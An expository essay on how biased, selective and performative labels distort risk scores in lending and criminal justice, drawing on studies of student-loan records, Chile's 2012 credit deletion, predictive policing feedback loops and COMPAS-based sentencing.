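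Height depends on conventions too. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether hair and shoes should count, and whether standing height is even the relevant quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. But these conventions leave more to facts about the world. A ruler can still be wrong by a centimetre after everyone has agreed to measure people barefoot, whereas the payment record gives the answer once the 90-day rule is agreed.

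Creditworthiness falls between the two. A default label can misrepresent a person's disposition to repay a particular loan, but creditworthiness has no single value until someone specifies the loan. Reoffending is closer to height. The law defines what counts as an assault, but whether Daniel committed one last Tuesday doesn't depend on whether anyone arrested him. An arrest label can be wrong about this in either direction, so it makes sense to ask how large the error is.

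Tools also attach categories to their scores, and designers choose the cut-offs between them. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Gordon*, in which a tool with three categories rated the defendant a high risk for another sexual offence and a tool with five rated him average. Neither tool was necessarily wrong, because both ratings could follow from the same probability if the designers put their cut-offs in different places. Even if the probabilities differed, both tools could be calibrated, like the models with and without rent records. Greene and colleagues argue that designers make many such choices, each defensible, and that the same person can get quite different scores as a result.

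### How a biased label can make more information harmful

Where there is a fact to miss, the worst errors are systematic ones. Suppose that Y* is 1 if a person reoffends and Y is 1 if the police arrest that person. Some offenders escape arrest, so the two differ. If every offender had the same chance of arrest, the label would understate the risk but would still rank people correctly. The label is *biased* if the chance of arrest also depends on something else, Z, such as the neighbourhood:

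P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, Z) varies with Z.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when a label is biased, giving a model more information can make its predictions of the true outcome worse, even though it improves predictions of the label. This is an exception to statisticians' usual advice to give a model all the available information, since it can ignore whatever is useless.

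In an invented example, 200 people each have one previous arrest. Half live in a heavily policed area, where police arrest 60% of those who reoffend, and half live in a lightly policed area, where police arrest 20%. Because offenders are more likely to be arrested in the heavily policed area, a person there with one arrest has probably committed fewer offences than a person with the same record in the lightly policed area. The example assumes that 30% of the people in the heavily policed area and 40% of those in the lightly policed area reoffend, and that police arrest nobody by mistake.

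| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend (Y*) | 30% | 40% |
| Share of reoffenders arrested | 60% | 20% |
| Share arrested (Y) | 18% | 8% |
| Forecast without neighbourhood | 13% | 13% |
| Forecast with neighbourhood | 18% | 8% |

The model that uses neighbourhood predicts arrests perfectly for both groups, but it assigns more than twice the risk to the group that is less likely to reoffend. Although the model without neighbourhood understates everyone's risk, its estimates are closer on average to the true reoffending rates, with a mean squared distance of 0.051 compared with 0.058.

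Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let X be the basic information, such as age and past arrests, and compare a simple model with a fuller one:

S = E[Y | X] and F = E[Y | X, Z].

Their theorem states that

if Cov(F, Y* | X) ≤ 0, then E[(S − Y*)²] ≤ E[(F − Y*)²].

If the fuller model's forecasts don't rise with the true outcome among people who look alike on the basic information, the simple model is at least as accurate about that outcome.

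The proof expands the squared error of the fuller model:

E[(F − Y*)²] = E[Y*²] + E[F²] − 2E[F·Y*].

The first term is the same for both models. The second is at least as large for F as for S because, among people with the same X, F has the same average as S but varies around that average. The third term can offset this extra variation only if the covariance is positive, meaning that F tends to be higher for people whose Y* is higher.

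A simpler test applies to models that are linear in Z. The modeller should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z is positively related to the label and negatively related to the true outcome, or the other way round. Neighbourhood in the example meets this condition. But if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to use more information holds.

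Nobody can check half of this condition without knowing Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The records included rearrests but not actual reoffending, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood affects crime. The model without neighbourhood did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and the model with neighbourhood did better when they were sufficiently more likely to. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which assumption is true, so this part of the study shows only that leaving information out may help.

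Jacobs and Wallach's evidence from medicine is stronger, because the researchers had something close to the true outcome. Some American health systems use predicted medical costs to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower for the same level of need.

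Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of that data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers checked which patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. Having at least three chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, but a much closer one than cost.

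The theorem assumes that Y* exists. This is reasonable for reoffending, but for creditworthiness the bank would first have to specify the loan.

### The outcomes of people who never got a loan

Some labels are missing, such as whether the applicants a bank turned down would have repaid their loans. A court learns whether a defendant will commit an offence while awaiting trial only if it releases the defendant. Labels that depend on earlier decisions in this way are called *selective labels*, and they cause problems when the people who made those decisions knew things that are not in the data.

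In a hypothetical example, a bank's loan officers interview 1,000 applicants, half with steady incomes and half with irregular ones, and approve 600. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "model unobservable" for information that the person deciding had but the model does not, such as what an officer learns in an interview. The table's last column shows how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted on the same loan, a number the bank never sees.

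| | Approved | Defaulted | Refused | Would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 450 | 27 (6%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Irregular income | 150 | 12 (8%) | 350 | 105 (30%) |
| All | 600 | 39 (6.5%) | 400 | 115 (29%) |

A model trained on the approved loans learns that irregular income raises the risk of default only from 6% to 8%. This is true of the people the officers approved, because the officers picked the safest applicants with irregular incomes. Of all 500 applicants with irregular incomes, 117 (23%) would default. If the bank replaced its officers with the model, it would approve nearly everyone and lose a lot of money.

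The bank can estimate P(Y = 1 | X, approved), but to decide about new applicants it needs P(Y = 1 | X) for everyone who applies. The two are equal if approval was unrelated to risk among people with the same X.

The error could also go the other way. Suppose the officers had refused people only because they disliked them, and the refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rates as approved ones. Then only 31 of the 400 would have defaulted, not 115. The first two columns of figures would be the same in both cases, so the bank could not tell which was true by analyzing the approved loans. It would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse, or compare the results of stricter and more lenient officers who handle similar applicants.

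A missing default label also differs from a missing diagnosis. A patient who is never scanned still either has a tumour or doesn't, but an applicant who never got a loan has no debt, so there is no default to discover. The last column of the table is about what would have happened on one particular loan.

### How policing writes the crime record

A bank decides who gets a loan and so who can repay or default, but in criminal justice the police also help to decide which outcomes are recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that compared enforcement with behaviour. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people who also delivered drugs. Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from mobile phone movements,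 and found that the number of tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after they adjusted for how much people sped.

Predictive policing systems forecast where crime will happen, and police departments send patrols there. The patrols make arrests, which go into the data for the next forecast. In 2017 Ensign and colleagues modelled this process with an urn of coloured balls.

In a simple version of the model, a city has two districts, North and South, with equal amounts of crime. An urn starts with one red ball for North and one blue ball for South. Each morning the police draw a ball, put it back and send their only patrol to the matching district. The patrol makes one arrest wherever it goes, and the police add another ball of that district's colour. Nobody records any crime in the other district that day.

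On the first day, each district has a 1/2 chance of being patrolled. Suppose the police draw red. The patrol makes an arrest in North, and the urn now holds two red balls and one blue. On the second day, the chance of going North is 2/3. If the police draw red again, there are three red balls and one blue, and the chance on the third day is 3/4. After a third red draw, North has four of the five balls. Someone who read the urn as a record of crime would conclude that North has four times as much crime as South.

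This is not a freak result. The chance of three red draws in a row is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

and the chance of three blue ones is the same, so one district or the other will have 80% of the balls after three days half the time. If the police had tossed a coin each morning, the chance of going to the same district three times would have been only 1/4.

More data doesn't correct the imbalance. After 98 days the urn holds 100 balls, and every split from 99–1 to 1–99 is equally likely. There is about an even chance that one district will have at least three-quarters of the balls. By then each new ball changes the proportions very little, so the split tends to last. If the city instead starts with a record of six arrests in North and four in South, North's share will stay at 60% on average, although the districts have equal crime. A forecast that most of next month's arrests will be in North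 will come true because the patrol will mostly be there.

The distortion is worse when crime rates differ. Suppose the patrol finds an offence on 60% of its visits to North and 40% of its visits to South. If it divides its time equally, 60% of arrests will be in North, which matches North's share of crime. But if it then makes 60% of its visits there, North's share of new arrests rises to 69%, because North now has both more crime and more patrols. If this continues, nearly all recorded arrests will eventually be in North. The model correctly identifies the district with more crime but greatly overestimates the difference.

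Real police records also include crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the patrol is. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback but cannot remove it entirely without a further correction. In the example, if residents of each district report as many crimes a day as the patrol would find on a visit, and the police add balls for both reported and discovered crimes, North's share settles at about 65%. That is far below the nearly 100% it reaches without reports, but still above its true 60%.

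One correction is to divide each arrest by the chance that a patrol would be in that district, which gives more weight to arrests in places where police seldom go. If the patrol goes North 80% of the time and South 20%, an arrest in North counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and an arrest in South as 1/0.2 = 5. With equal crime and one arrest per visit, each district then adds an average of 1 to the record per day (0.8 × 1.25 for North and 0.2 × 5 for South). This requires a police department to record where it sent its patrols as well as whom they arrested, and to send some patrols to every district, because no weighting can recover crimes in a district that they never visit.

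## When the credit record is changed by decree

A government can change millions of credit records without any borrower paying or missing a bill. Chile did this with small defaults in 2012, and the United States did it with student loans from 2020. On one view, such a decree only hides information, so borrowers are as likely to repay as before, but their scores predict repayment less accurately. On another view, the decree changes borrowers' standing with lenders, which affects how much they can borrow and perhaps how they behave afterwards.

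### What happened to student-loan records

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government paused payments on federal student loans and stopped charging interest on them. The Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers’ Credit Access* (2025) estimates that the pause covered about 38 million people. The roughly 17 million who had been in active repayment saved an average of $280 a month.

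The government also marked every loan that was late but not yet in default as current. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the median credit score of borrowers who had been behind in 2019 rose from 501 at the end of that year to 575 a year later. In late 2022 the Fresh Start programme did the same for loans in default. The median score of borrowers who had been in default in 2019 rose from 564 in early 2022 to 608 in early 2023. Both medians were still below 620, the New York Fed's cutoff for subprime.

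Payments restarted in October 2023, but for another year the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus. Credit reports showed less than 1% of student debt as seriously late. To estimate how much was overdue, Liberty Street Economics added the late loans in the Education Department's own data to the late loans that the government did not own, and divided the total by all student debt. This "shadow" delinquency rate reached 15.6% in September 2024, compared with about 14% in 2019. The gap between the shadow and official rates is partly due to their definitions, since the shadow rate counts loans from 30 days late and the official rate from 90. The shadow rate dipped in the spring of 2024 because the department reset loans to current in its data once they were more than 90 days late.

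Late student-loan payments returned to credit reports in the first three months of 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reports that more than 2.2 million borrowers lost over 100 points on their credit scores, and more than a million of those lost at least 150. The table compares these losses with the average effect of a new student-loan delinquency before the pandemic.

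| Score before | Newly late borrowers, early 2025 | Average change, early 2025 | Average change, 2016–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 | −87 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 | −143 to −165 |
| 720 and above | 0.4 million | −177 | −165 to −171 |

The mark lowered borrowers' scores by about as much as it had before the pause. The drop was largest for people with high scores, whose files had contained few other signs of trouble.

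A federal student loan defaults after 270 days of missed payments, three times the Basel threshold, so new defaults did not appear until late 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that about 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. These borrowers' average credit score fell from 567 in the third quarter of 2024 to 476 at the end of 2025.

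*Student Loan Defaults Nearly Doubled In A Year* (Farrington, 2026) reports that 9.8 million people were in default on $250.4 billion in student loans by December 2026, nearly twice as many people as a year earlier. *New York Fed* (Farrington, 2026) reports that the share of student debt at least 90 days late or in default rose from 9.4% to 10.9% in the year to the end of September, but that the rate at which balances newly became that late fell from 14.26% to 7.72%.

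The number of defaulters also depends on which record is used. Credit bureaus remove a default after seven years, even if the debt is unpaid. In early 2025 about 5.3 million people were in default on federal student loans, but Liberty Street Economics found that only about 1.7 million of them still had the default on their credit reports. A lender who relied on those reports would have missed about two-thirds of the defaulters.

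Borrowers could be wrong about their own status. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As defaults on student loans surge*, describe a Texas woman who thought bankruptcy had wiped out her student loans. She learned from a credit-monitoring service that she owed $94,298 and was in default. Meanwhile, about 7 million borrowers on the SAVE repayment plan could not fall behind, because the government had suspended their payments in response to a lawsuit over the plan.

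### Whether "current" was true

In 2020 the government reduced borrowers' monthly payments to zero, so a borrower whom the department marked as current really was current from then on, although she had missed payments in 2019. Payments were due again from October 2023. A borrower who skipped one was late under the terms of her loan, but the government kept this off her credit report.

It is less clear whether the higher scores were wrong. Suppose a score forecasts whether any of a person's accounts will appear on a credit report as 90 days late within two years. In 2021, a borrower who had only ever struggled with her student loan was unlikely to get such an entry, because the loan required no payments. Her risk of a *recorded* failure had fallen, so a higher score could be well calibrated for that label. But it could still overstate how reliably she would pay once student loan payments resumed,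 which a lender offering her a five-year car loan would want to know.

### Better scores or more cash

The pause improved people's records and left them with more money at the same time, so either could explain what they did next.

To isolate the effect of the records, the Boston Fed's researchers compared student-loan holders aged 25 to 40 who had a default on file before the pandemic with holders who did not. They made the comparison within the same initial score band and controlled for age and fixed differences between individuals. By mid-2021, scores had risen 27 points more for people with a past default. By mid-2023, among people whose initial scores were good (670 to 739), average credit card limits had risen about $2,300 more for those with a past default, and their card balances had also grown more. The researchers' explanation is that one erased default makes a large difference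 for someone with an otherwise clean file.

The dates do not fit this explanation perfectly. New York Fed researchers place the erasure of defaults in late 2022, more than a year after the 27-point gap opened. So some of that gap probably had other causes, such as old defaults counting for less as they aged. The rise in card limits by mid-2023 fits better, and Fresh Start gave borrowers no new cash, because their payments had already stopped.

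Chava, Tookes and Zhang studied borrowers who had fallen behind on a student loan in the two years before the pandemic. They paired people with federal loans, which the government paused automatically, with people who had private loans and generally had to keep paying (Levitt, 2023, *Did Student Loan Forbearance Push Distressed Borrowers Further into Debt?*). The people in each pair had similar credit scores, incomes, ages, debts and postcodes. In the first year the federal borrowers' scores rose by nearly 70 points, but the researchers attribute only 13.4 of those points to the pause.

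This casts doubt on how much of the rise from 501 to 575 was due to the decree. Many people selected because they were in trouble in 2019 will have recovered by 2020, and stimulus cheques helped borrowers of both kinds.

The federal borrowers' credit card debt grew 12% more than the private borrowers', and their car debt grew 4.6% more. About sixteen months into the pause, they began to fall behind on cards and car loans at a higher rate, although they still had no student-loan payments. Better scores may have let them borrow more than they could repay, or the extra cash may have encouraged them to take on debts that later became a burden. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the federal borrowers had both the extra cash and the cleaner records.

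Dinerstein, Yannelis and Chen (2023), in *Debt Moratoria*, came closer to separating them. Before 2010 the government ran two student-loan programmes with identical terms, one funded by the Treasury and the other by private banks. In 2020 it could pause only the loans it owned. Colleges had chosen the programme, and many students did not know which one they were in, so the researchers treat the assignment as close to random. They compared about 300,000 borrowers whose payments stopped with about 355,000 whose payments continued. The first group's payments fell by an average of $138 a month relative to the second group's.

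They then divided the borrowers by whether they had ever been behind on a loan. Payments fell by similar amounts in both groups, but the records changed very differently.

| | Ever behind before the pause | Never behind |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on credit score | +28 points | +2 points |
| Effect on mortgage debt | −$120 | +$917 |
| Effect on all debt except student loans | Small decrease | Large increase |

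The extra borrowing came from people whose scores hardly moved. If better scores had been the main reason for it, people who had been behind on payments should have borrowed the most. The researchers conclude that cash increased the demand for credit, for example by allowing people to afford a down payment. They also found no fall in late payments on other debts.

This result conflicts with the other two studies, in which people with troubled records did borrow more. The samples may explain part of the difference. Dinerstein and colleagues included only people who had taken out their last student loan by 2010. The Boston Fed points out that many people who still owed money on such old loans had probably fallen behind. A gain of 28 points may have made little difference to borrowers whose scores were still too low for most lenders. The Boston study found its largest effects among people who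 already had good scores.

### Deleting records without changing payments

In February 2012, a law in Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. Press reports said it was meant as relief after the 2010 earthquake. It applied to 2.8 million people, 21% of Chilean adults. The law gave them no money, and they still owed their debts. Banks could still see defaults at other banks through the banking regulator, but they could no longer see unpaid utility bills, bounced cheques or defaults at department stores, which are large consumer lenders in Chile.

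Such a deletion also affects people who have never defaulted. Suppose that 1,000 applicants look alike except that 200 have an old default on file. Of those 200, 30% will default again, while 10% of the other 800 will default for the first time. Once the file stops showing old defaults, a lender can only assign everyone the average risk, 14%. The 200 then look much safer than they are, and the 800 look somewhat riskier. If 400 of the applicants had old defaults, the average would be 18%, and the people with clean files would lose more.

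In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) measured both effects. They had the deleted records, so they could train a model to predict bank defaults over the next six months with and without those records. They then sorted borrowers by how much the prediction changed. They used the roughly one third whose prediction changed by less than 15% in either direction as the baseline. Before the law, the other two groups' borrowing had moved in parallel with the baseline group's.

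| | Predicted default rose | Predicted default fell |
|---|---|---|
| Number of borrowers | 2.1 million | 608,000 |
| Average change in predicted default | +22% | −29% |
| Average new borrowing before the law, over six months | 215,000 pesos | 141,000 pesos |
| Effect of the law on borrowing | −6.4% | +11.8% |

Because far more people lost than gained, total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from a base of 26%. Borrowing fell by a larger percentage among poorer people, many of whom had not defaulted but otherwise resembled the defaulters.

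These estimates assume that the law did not affect the baseline group. Liberman and colleagues checked this by comparing people whose defaults were just under 2.5 million pesos with people whose defaults were just over that limit, and whose records the bureaus kept. In the baseline group, the two sides borrowed similar amounts after the law. Among people whose predicted default fell, those just under the limit borrowed considerably more than those just over it. People with nearly the same defaults could therefore expect different amounts of credit because of where the law set the limit.

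A smaller deletion took place in the United States in July 2017, when the three national credit bureaus removed all civil judgments and about half of tax liens from credit reports. A civil judgment might be a court order to pay a debt collector, and a tax lien is the government's claim on the property of someone who owes tax. The bureaus had been attaching some of these records to the wrong people, so they had agreed with 31 state attorneys general to raise their standards of accuracy. The records they removed did not meet the new standards.

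Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, followed the people affected in a sample of about five million credit records. Among people with scores of 700 or below, 11.8% had one of these public records. After losing it, those who had one became 2.3 percentage points more likely to have a credit card, from 48.4%, and 1.3 points more likely to have a car loan, from 31.4%. Their existing card limits rose by 7.9% and their card debt by 14.7%. Another version of the paper gives smaller increases of 1.2 points for credit cards and 0.5 points for car loans, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

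People without public records were affected too. The share of low-score consumers with a public record ranged from 5% to 35% across states, partly because suing a debtor costs several times as much in some states as in others. As in the example of the 1,000 applicants, clean files lost more of their value where public records were common, and credit moved from people in those places to people elsewhere. Fulford and Nagypál ruled out a large change in total credit but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen slightly.

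### A steady propensity or a changed standing

There is good evidence that the deleted records contained information about future repayment. In Chile, the model without them underestimated how often past defaulters would default again and overestimated the risk for everyone else. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, because banks could still see much else about each borrower. Three years later, the number of people with a reported default had nearly returned to its old level, and many people whose records the law had cleared had defaulted on new debts.

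American student loans followed a similar pattern in total. In early 2025, 13.7% of student-loan borrowers were at least 90 days late or in default, close to the 14.4% of early 2020. Credit scores also still helped predict who would fall behind while the government was keeping missed student-loan payments off credit records. About 28% of student-loan borrowers had subprime scores in 2024, but they made up 57% of those who became newly late in early 2025. These figures imply that roughly 26% of subprime borrowers became newly late, compared with 8% of the rest. The scores could still reflect late payments on credit cards and car loans, and people who struggle with one debt often struggle with others.

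But the people in trouble were often different from those before. Liberty Street Economics looked up the 2019 status of borrowers who defaulted in late 2025 and early 2026. Only about a quarter had been late or in default. Nearly 30% had been paying on time, and almost half either had not yet borrowed or had no payment due.

This doesn't show that past lateness is uninformative, because borrowers with no payment due in 2019 couldn't have missed one. About 45% of the new defaulters who had payments due in 2019 had been behind, while fewer than a quarter of all borrowers with payments due in early 2020 were seriously late. The two counts may define lateness differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that earlier trouble predicted later default. Even so, a lender who had kept the 2019 records would have failed to identify most of the people who defaulted.

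The evidence that a decree changes people's standing is at least as strong. In Chile and in the 2017 American deletion, nobody's income or debts changed, but lenders gave more credit to people whose records had improved. In Chile they also gave less to people whose own records had not changed. For some of the Americans who gained in 2017, the deletion corrected an error, because their files had listed another person's court judgment, but for the rest it removed a true and somewhat informative fact. If a credit file lacked a name and a date of birth, a lender could not tell from the file alone whether the judgment was really that person's.

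A decree can leave a borrower's propensity to repay a given loan unchanged and still change which loans she is offered, which is compatible with both views. The views differ on whether her new standing then changes how she behaves, and the evidence on that question is weak. Chava, Tookes and Zhang found more late payments after the pause, but the borrowers they studied had also received extra cash. Dinerstein and colleagues found no change in late payments on other debts. In Chile, defaults rose slightly among people who lost credit and fell slightly among people who gained it, but neither change was statistically significant.

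The fall in scores since 2025 does not settle the matter either. By early 2026, 56% of the new student-loan defaulters with credit cards were behind on a card, and nearly 40% of those with car loans were behind on one. Losing access to credit may have pushed some of them into arrears, since they could no longer borrow to get through a bad month. Or they may have lost a job and missed all their payments at once. Both explanations predict low scores and widespread arrears.

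Researchers could run a better test by comparing people just below and just above Chile's limit of 2.5 million pesos, who had nearly the same debts and no extra cash, to see which group fell behind more often in later years. They would have to compare defaults per loan as well as per person, because people who can borrow more have more loans to default on.

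## When a decision based on the score changes the outcome

A score can change an outcome only if somebody acts on it. A judge or lender uses the score to make a decision, the decision changes what happens to the person, and what happens to the person changes what they do. The evidence from student loans and from Chile leaves the last step in doubt. Researchers know more about that step in criminal justice, because many courts assign cases to judges almost at random and some sentencing rules have sharp cut-offs.

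A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the outcome it predicts. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) describe how a risk score could do this. Their invented defendant, Tyler, is 18 and has no criminal record when the police arrest him for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute it. A risk assessment tool rates him a high risk for violence, so the judge rules out probation and imposes the maximum sentence of five years in prison. A cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang that offers protection if he does jobs for it later. Within six months of leaving prison, he shoots a man dead in a robbery. Anyone who checked the forecast against Tyler's record would count it as correct, but on probation he would not have joined the gang or shot anyone.

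The argument has two premises: risk scores can affect sentences, and time in prison can make people more likely to reoffend. If both are true, a tool can be accurate because it helped to cause what it forecast. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that such cases could occur unnoticed, though they do not claim to have found a real case like Tyler's. Developers test a tool by comparing its forecasts with what people later did, and this comparison cannot show why the two agree.

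### How a forecast can make itself accurate

Suppose that 100 similar defendants would reoffend at a rate of 30% on probation and 50% after prison. If a tool predicts a 50% risk and the judge therefore sends them to prison, 50 reoffend and the tool is perfectly calibrated. If it predicts a 30% risk and the judge therefore gives them probation, 30 reoffend and the tool is again perfectly calibrated. Either forecast would be right, because the defendants' risk depends on the sentence they receive.

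A tool that ignores the sentence learns a mixture of the two. If p(x) is the share of people with characteristics x whom judges sent to prison, and judges chose among such people at random, then

r(x) = p(x) · r(x, prison) + [1 − p(x)] · r(x, probation).

A characteristic can therefore predict reoffending just because judges imprison people who have it. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that, by a fluke, courts have imprisoned defendants with blue hair more often than others. They contrast these defendants with members of a white supremacist terrorist organisation, who will return to violence whatever their sentence. The table adds invented figures to these examples.

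| | Sent to prison | Reoffend after prison | Reoffend on probation | Reoffend overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hair | 80% | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Members of the violent group | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 50% | 30% | 38% |

Overall, people with blue hair reoffend more than everyone else (46% against 38%), but hair colour makes no difference among people who went to prison or among people on probation. Statisticians call comparing people within each sentence *conditioning* on imprisonment. Membership of the violent group still predicts reoffending under either sentence, so its predictive value does not come only from how judges treat members.

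The original mistake can also come from judges. In another example from Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, judges in past decades wrongly believe that men are more likely to reoffend than otherwise similar women, so they send men to prison in close cases. Prison then makes those men more likely to reoffend, and the belief becomes true. A developer who later analyses the records finds that being male predicts reoffending, and a tool that includes it gives judges a new reason to keep imprisoning men. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no tool whose developers have taken this into account. They note that COMPAS drew heavily on an earlier reconviction score, whose designers said they had not allowed for any effect of the sentence.

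Conditioning on imprisonment can also mislead. Suppose that half of defendants, with or without blue hair, are aggressive, which judges can see but the files do not record. Aggressive defendants reoffend at 60% and the rest at 20%, whatever the sentence. Judges imprison everyone who is aggressive and everyone with blue hair. People with and without blue hair reoffend at the same overall rate, 40%. Among prisoners, the rate is 40% for those with blue hair but 60% for the others, because the others are all aggressive. Someone who looked only at prisoners would wrongly conclude that people with blue hair are less likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept that their method is crude and that separating the two kinds of predictor in practice may be extremely difficult.

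### From score to sentence

Their main example of a score affecting a sentence is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's COMPAS scores. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It uses a criminal file and an interview to rate a person from one to ten on three risks: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

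The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Even so, when the judge ruled out probation, the reasons given were the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision. (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call this the maximum penalty, but the court's opinion puts the maximum at seventeen and a half years.)

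When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge replied that it would have been the same without the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen object that the judge did not say whether different scores would have changed it. A judge who already thinks a defendant is dangerous may impose the same sentence with a high score or no score, but hesitate if the score is low.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and let judges keep using COMPAS within limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, but they may consider them, though not as the deciding factor, in assessing whether the offender "can be supervised safely and effectively in the community". These questions seem hard to separate, since an offender who cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually go to prison.

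One case cannot show how much scores matter in general. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing. One of them, Virginia, began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. If the score fell below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. The cut-off allows a good test because researchers can compare people just above and just below it, as others did at Chile's limit of 2.5 million pesos.

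Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it. Their sentences were about 23% longer, a difference of less than two months against an average of about eleven months. Scores seem to have affected sentences away from the cut-off too. After Virginia adopted the tool, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

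Judges still followed their own views much of the time, and one likened using the scores to going to psychics. They gave an alternative to custody to 44% of the people for whom the tool recommended one, and to 16% of the others. Judges often treat youth as a reason for mercy, and they were especially lenient with defendants under 23, even though being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score. Having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult adds only 9. The jump at the cut-off shrank after the first two years, and in most later years it was too small to distinguish from zero.

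Virginia introduced another tool, for sex offenders, that could only recommend longer sentences. People just above its first cut-off received longer sentences. Overall, however, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a score below that cut-off made judges more willing to be lenient, since they could point to it if the person reoffended.

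A score's effect also depends on the consequences officials attach to it. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) reports that a compulsory pretrial tool in Kentucky led judges to release more low-risk and medium-risk defendants and fewer high-risk ones. In New Jersey, after police rearrested several people whom courts had released on gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to make the state's tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. The meaning of "high risk" also varies. Green reports that, in some tools, people in the highest category have a rearrest rate of only 3.8%.

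### From sentence to reoffending

Prison could plausibly lead to more crime. A Scottish Government review of the research mentions the influence of other prisoners and the loss of jobs, housing and social ties as possible reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a warning from the American Bar Association that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend if they are placed among higher-risk ones. But people in prison also have little opportunity to commit crimes outside it, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. Prison could therefore increase or reduce crime overall, and its effect could change over time.

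The College of Policing, a British professional body, summarises a review of 116 studies, nearly 80% of them American, and concludes that custodial sentences have on the whole increased reoffending. The increase is slight at most. The alternatives ranged from probation and fines to dismissal of the case, which spares a person a conviction as well as a prison term.

*Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of conviction and incarceration using about twenty years of felony cases in Virginia. Some judges convict or imprison more often than others, and the courts assign cases among them more or less by chance, so researchers can compare similar defendants who got stricter or more lenient judges. Incarceration reduced new charges and convictions in the first year compared with a conviction that did not lead to jail or prison, but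 it had no lasting effect. Conviction without incarceration led to a large and lasting increase in new charges and convictions compared with dismissal, perhaps because of the felony record itself.

These estimates depend on assumptions about how judges choose between three outcomes, and the researchers' tests rejected the simplest version of those assumptions. They argue that the resulting bias is unlikely to reverse their finding about conviction, and a second method gave similar results. Their measures also cannot show whether convicted people committed more crimes or prosecutors became more willing to charge them.

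This does not fit Tyler's story well, because his judge was choosing between prison and probation, and he would have been convicted either way. The Virginia evidence does not show that choosing prison over probation makes people reoffend more on average. An earlier research review, which Humphries and colleagues summarise, likewise found that imprisonment after conviction generally has no long-term effect. Even if the average effect is zero, prison could still make some people worse, as it did Tyler, and help others.

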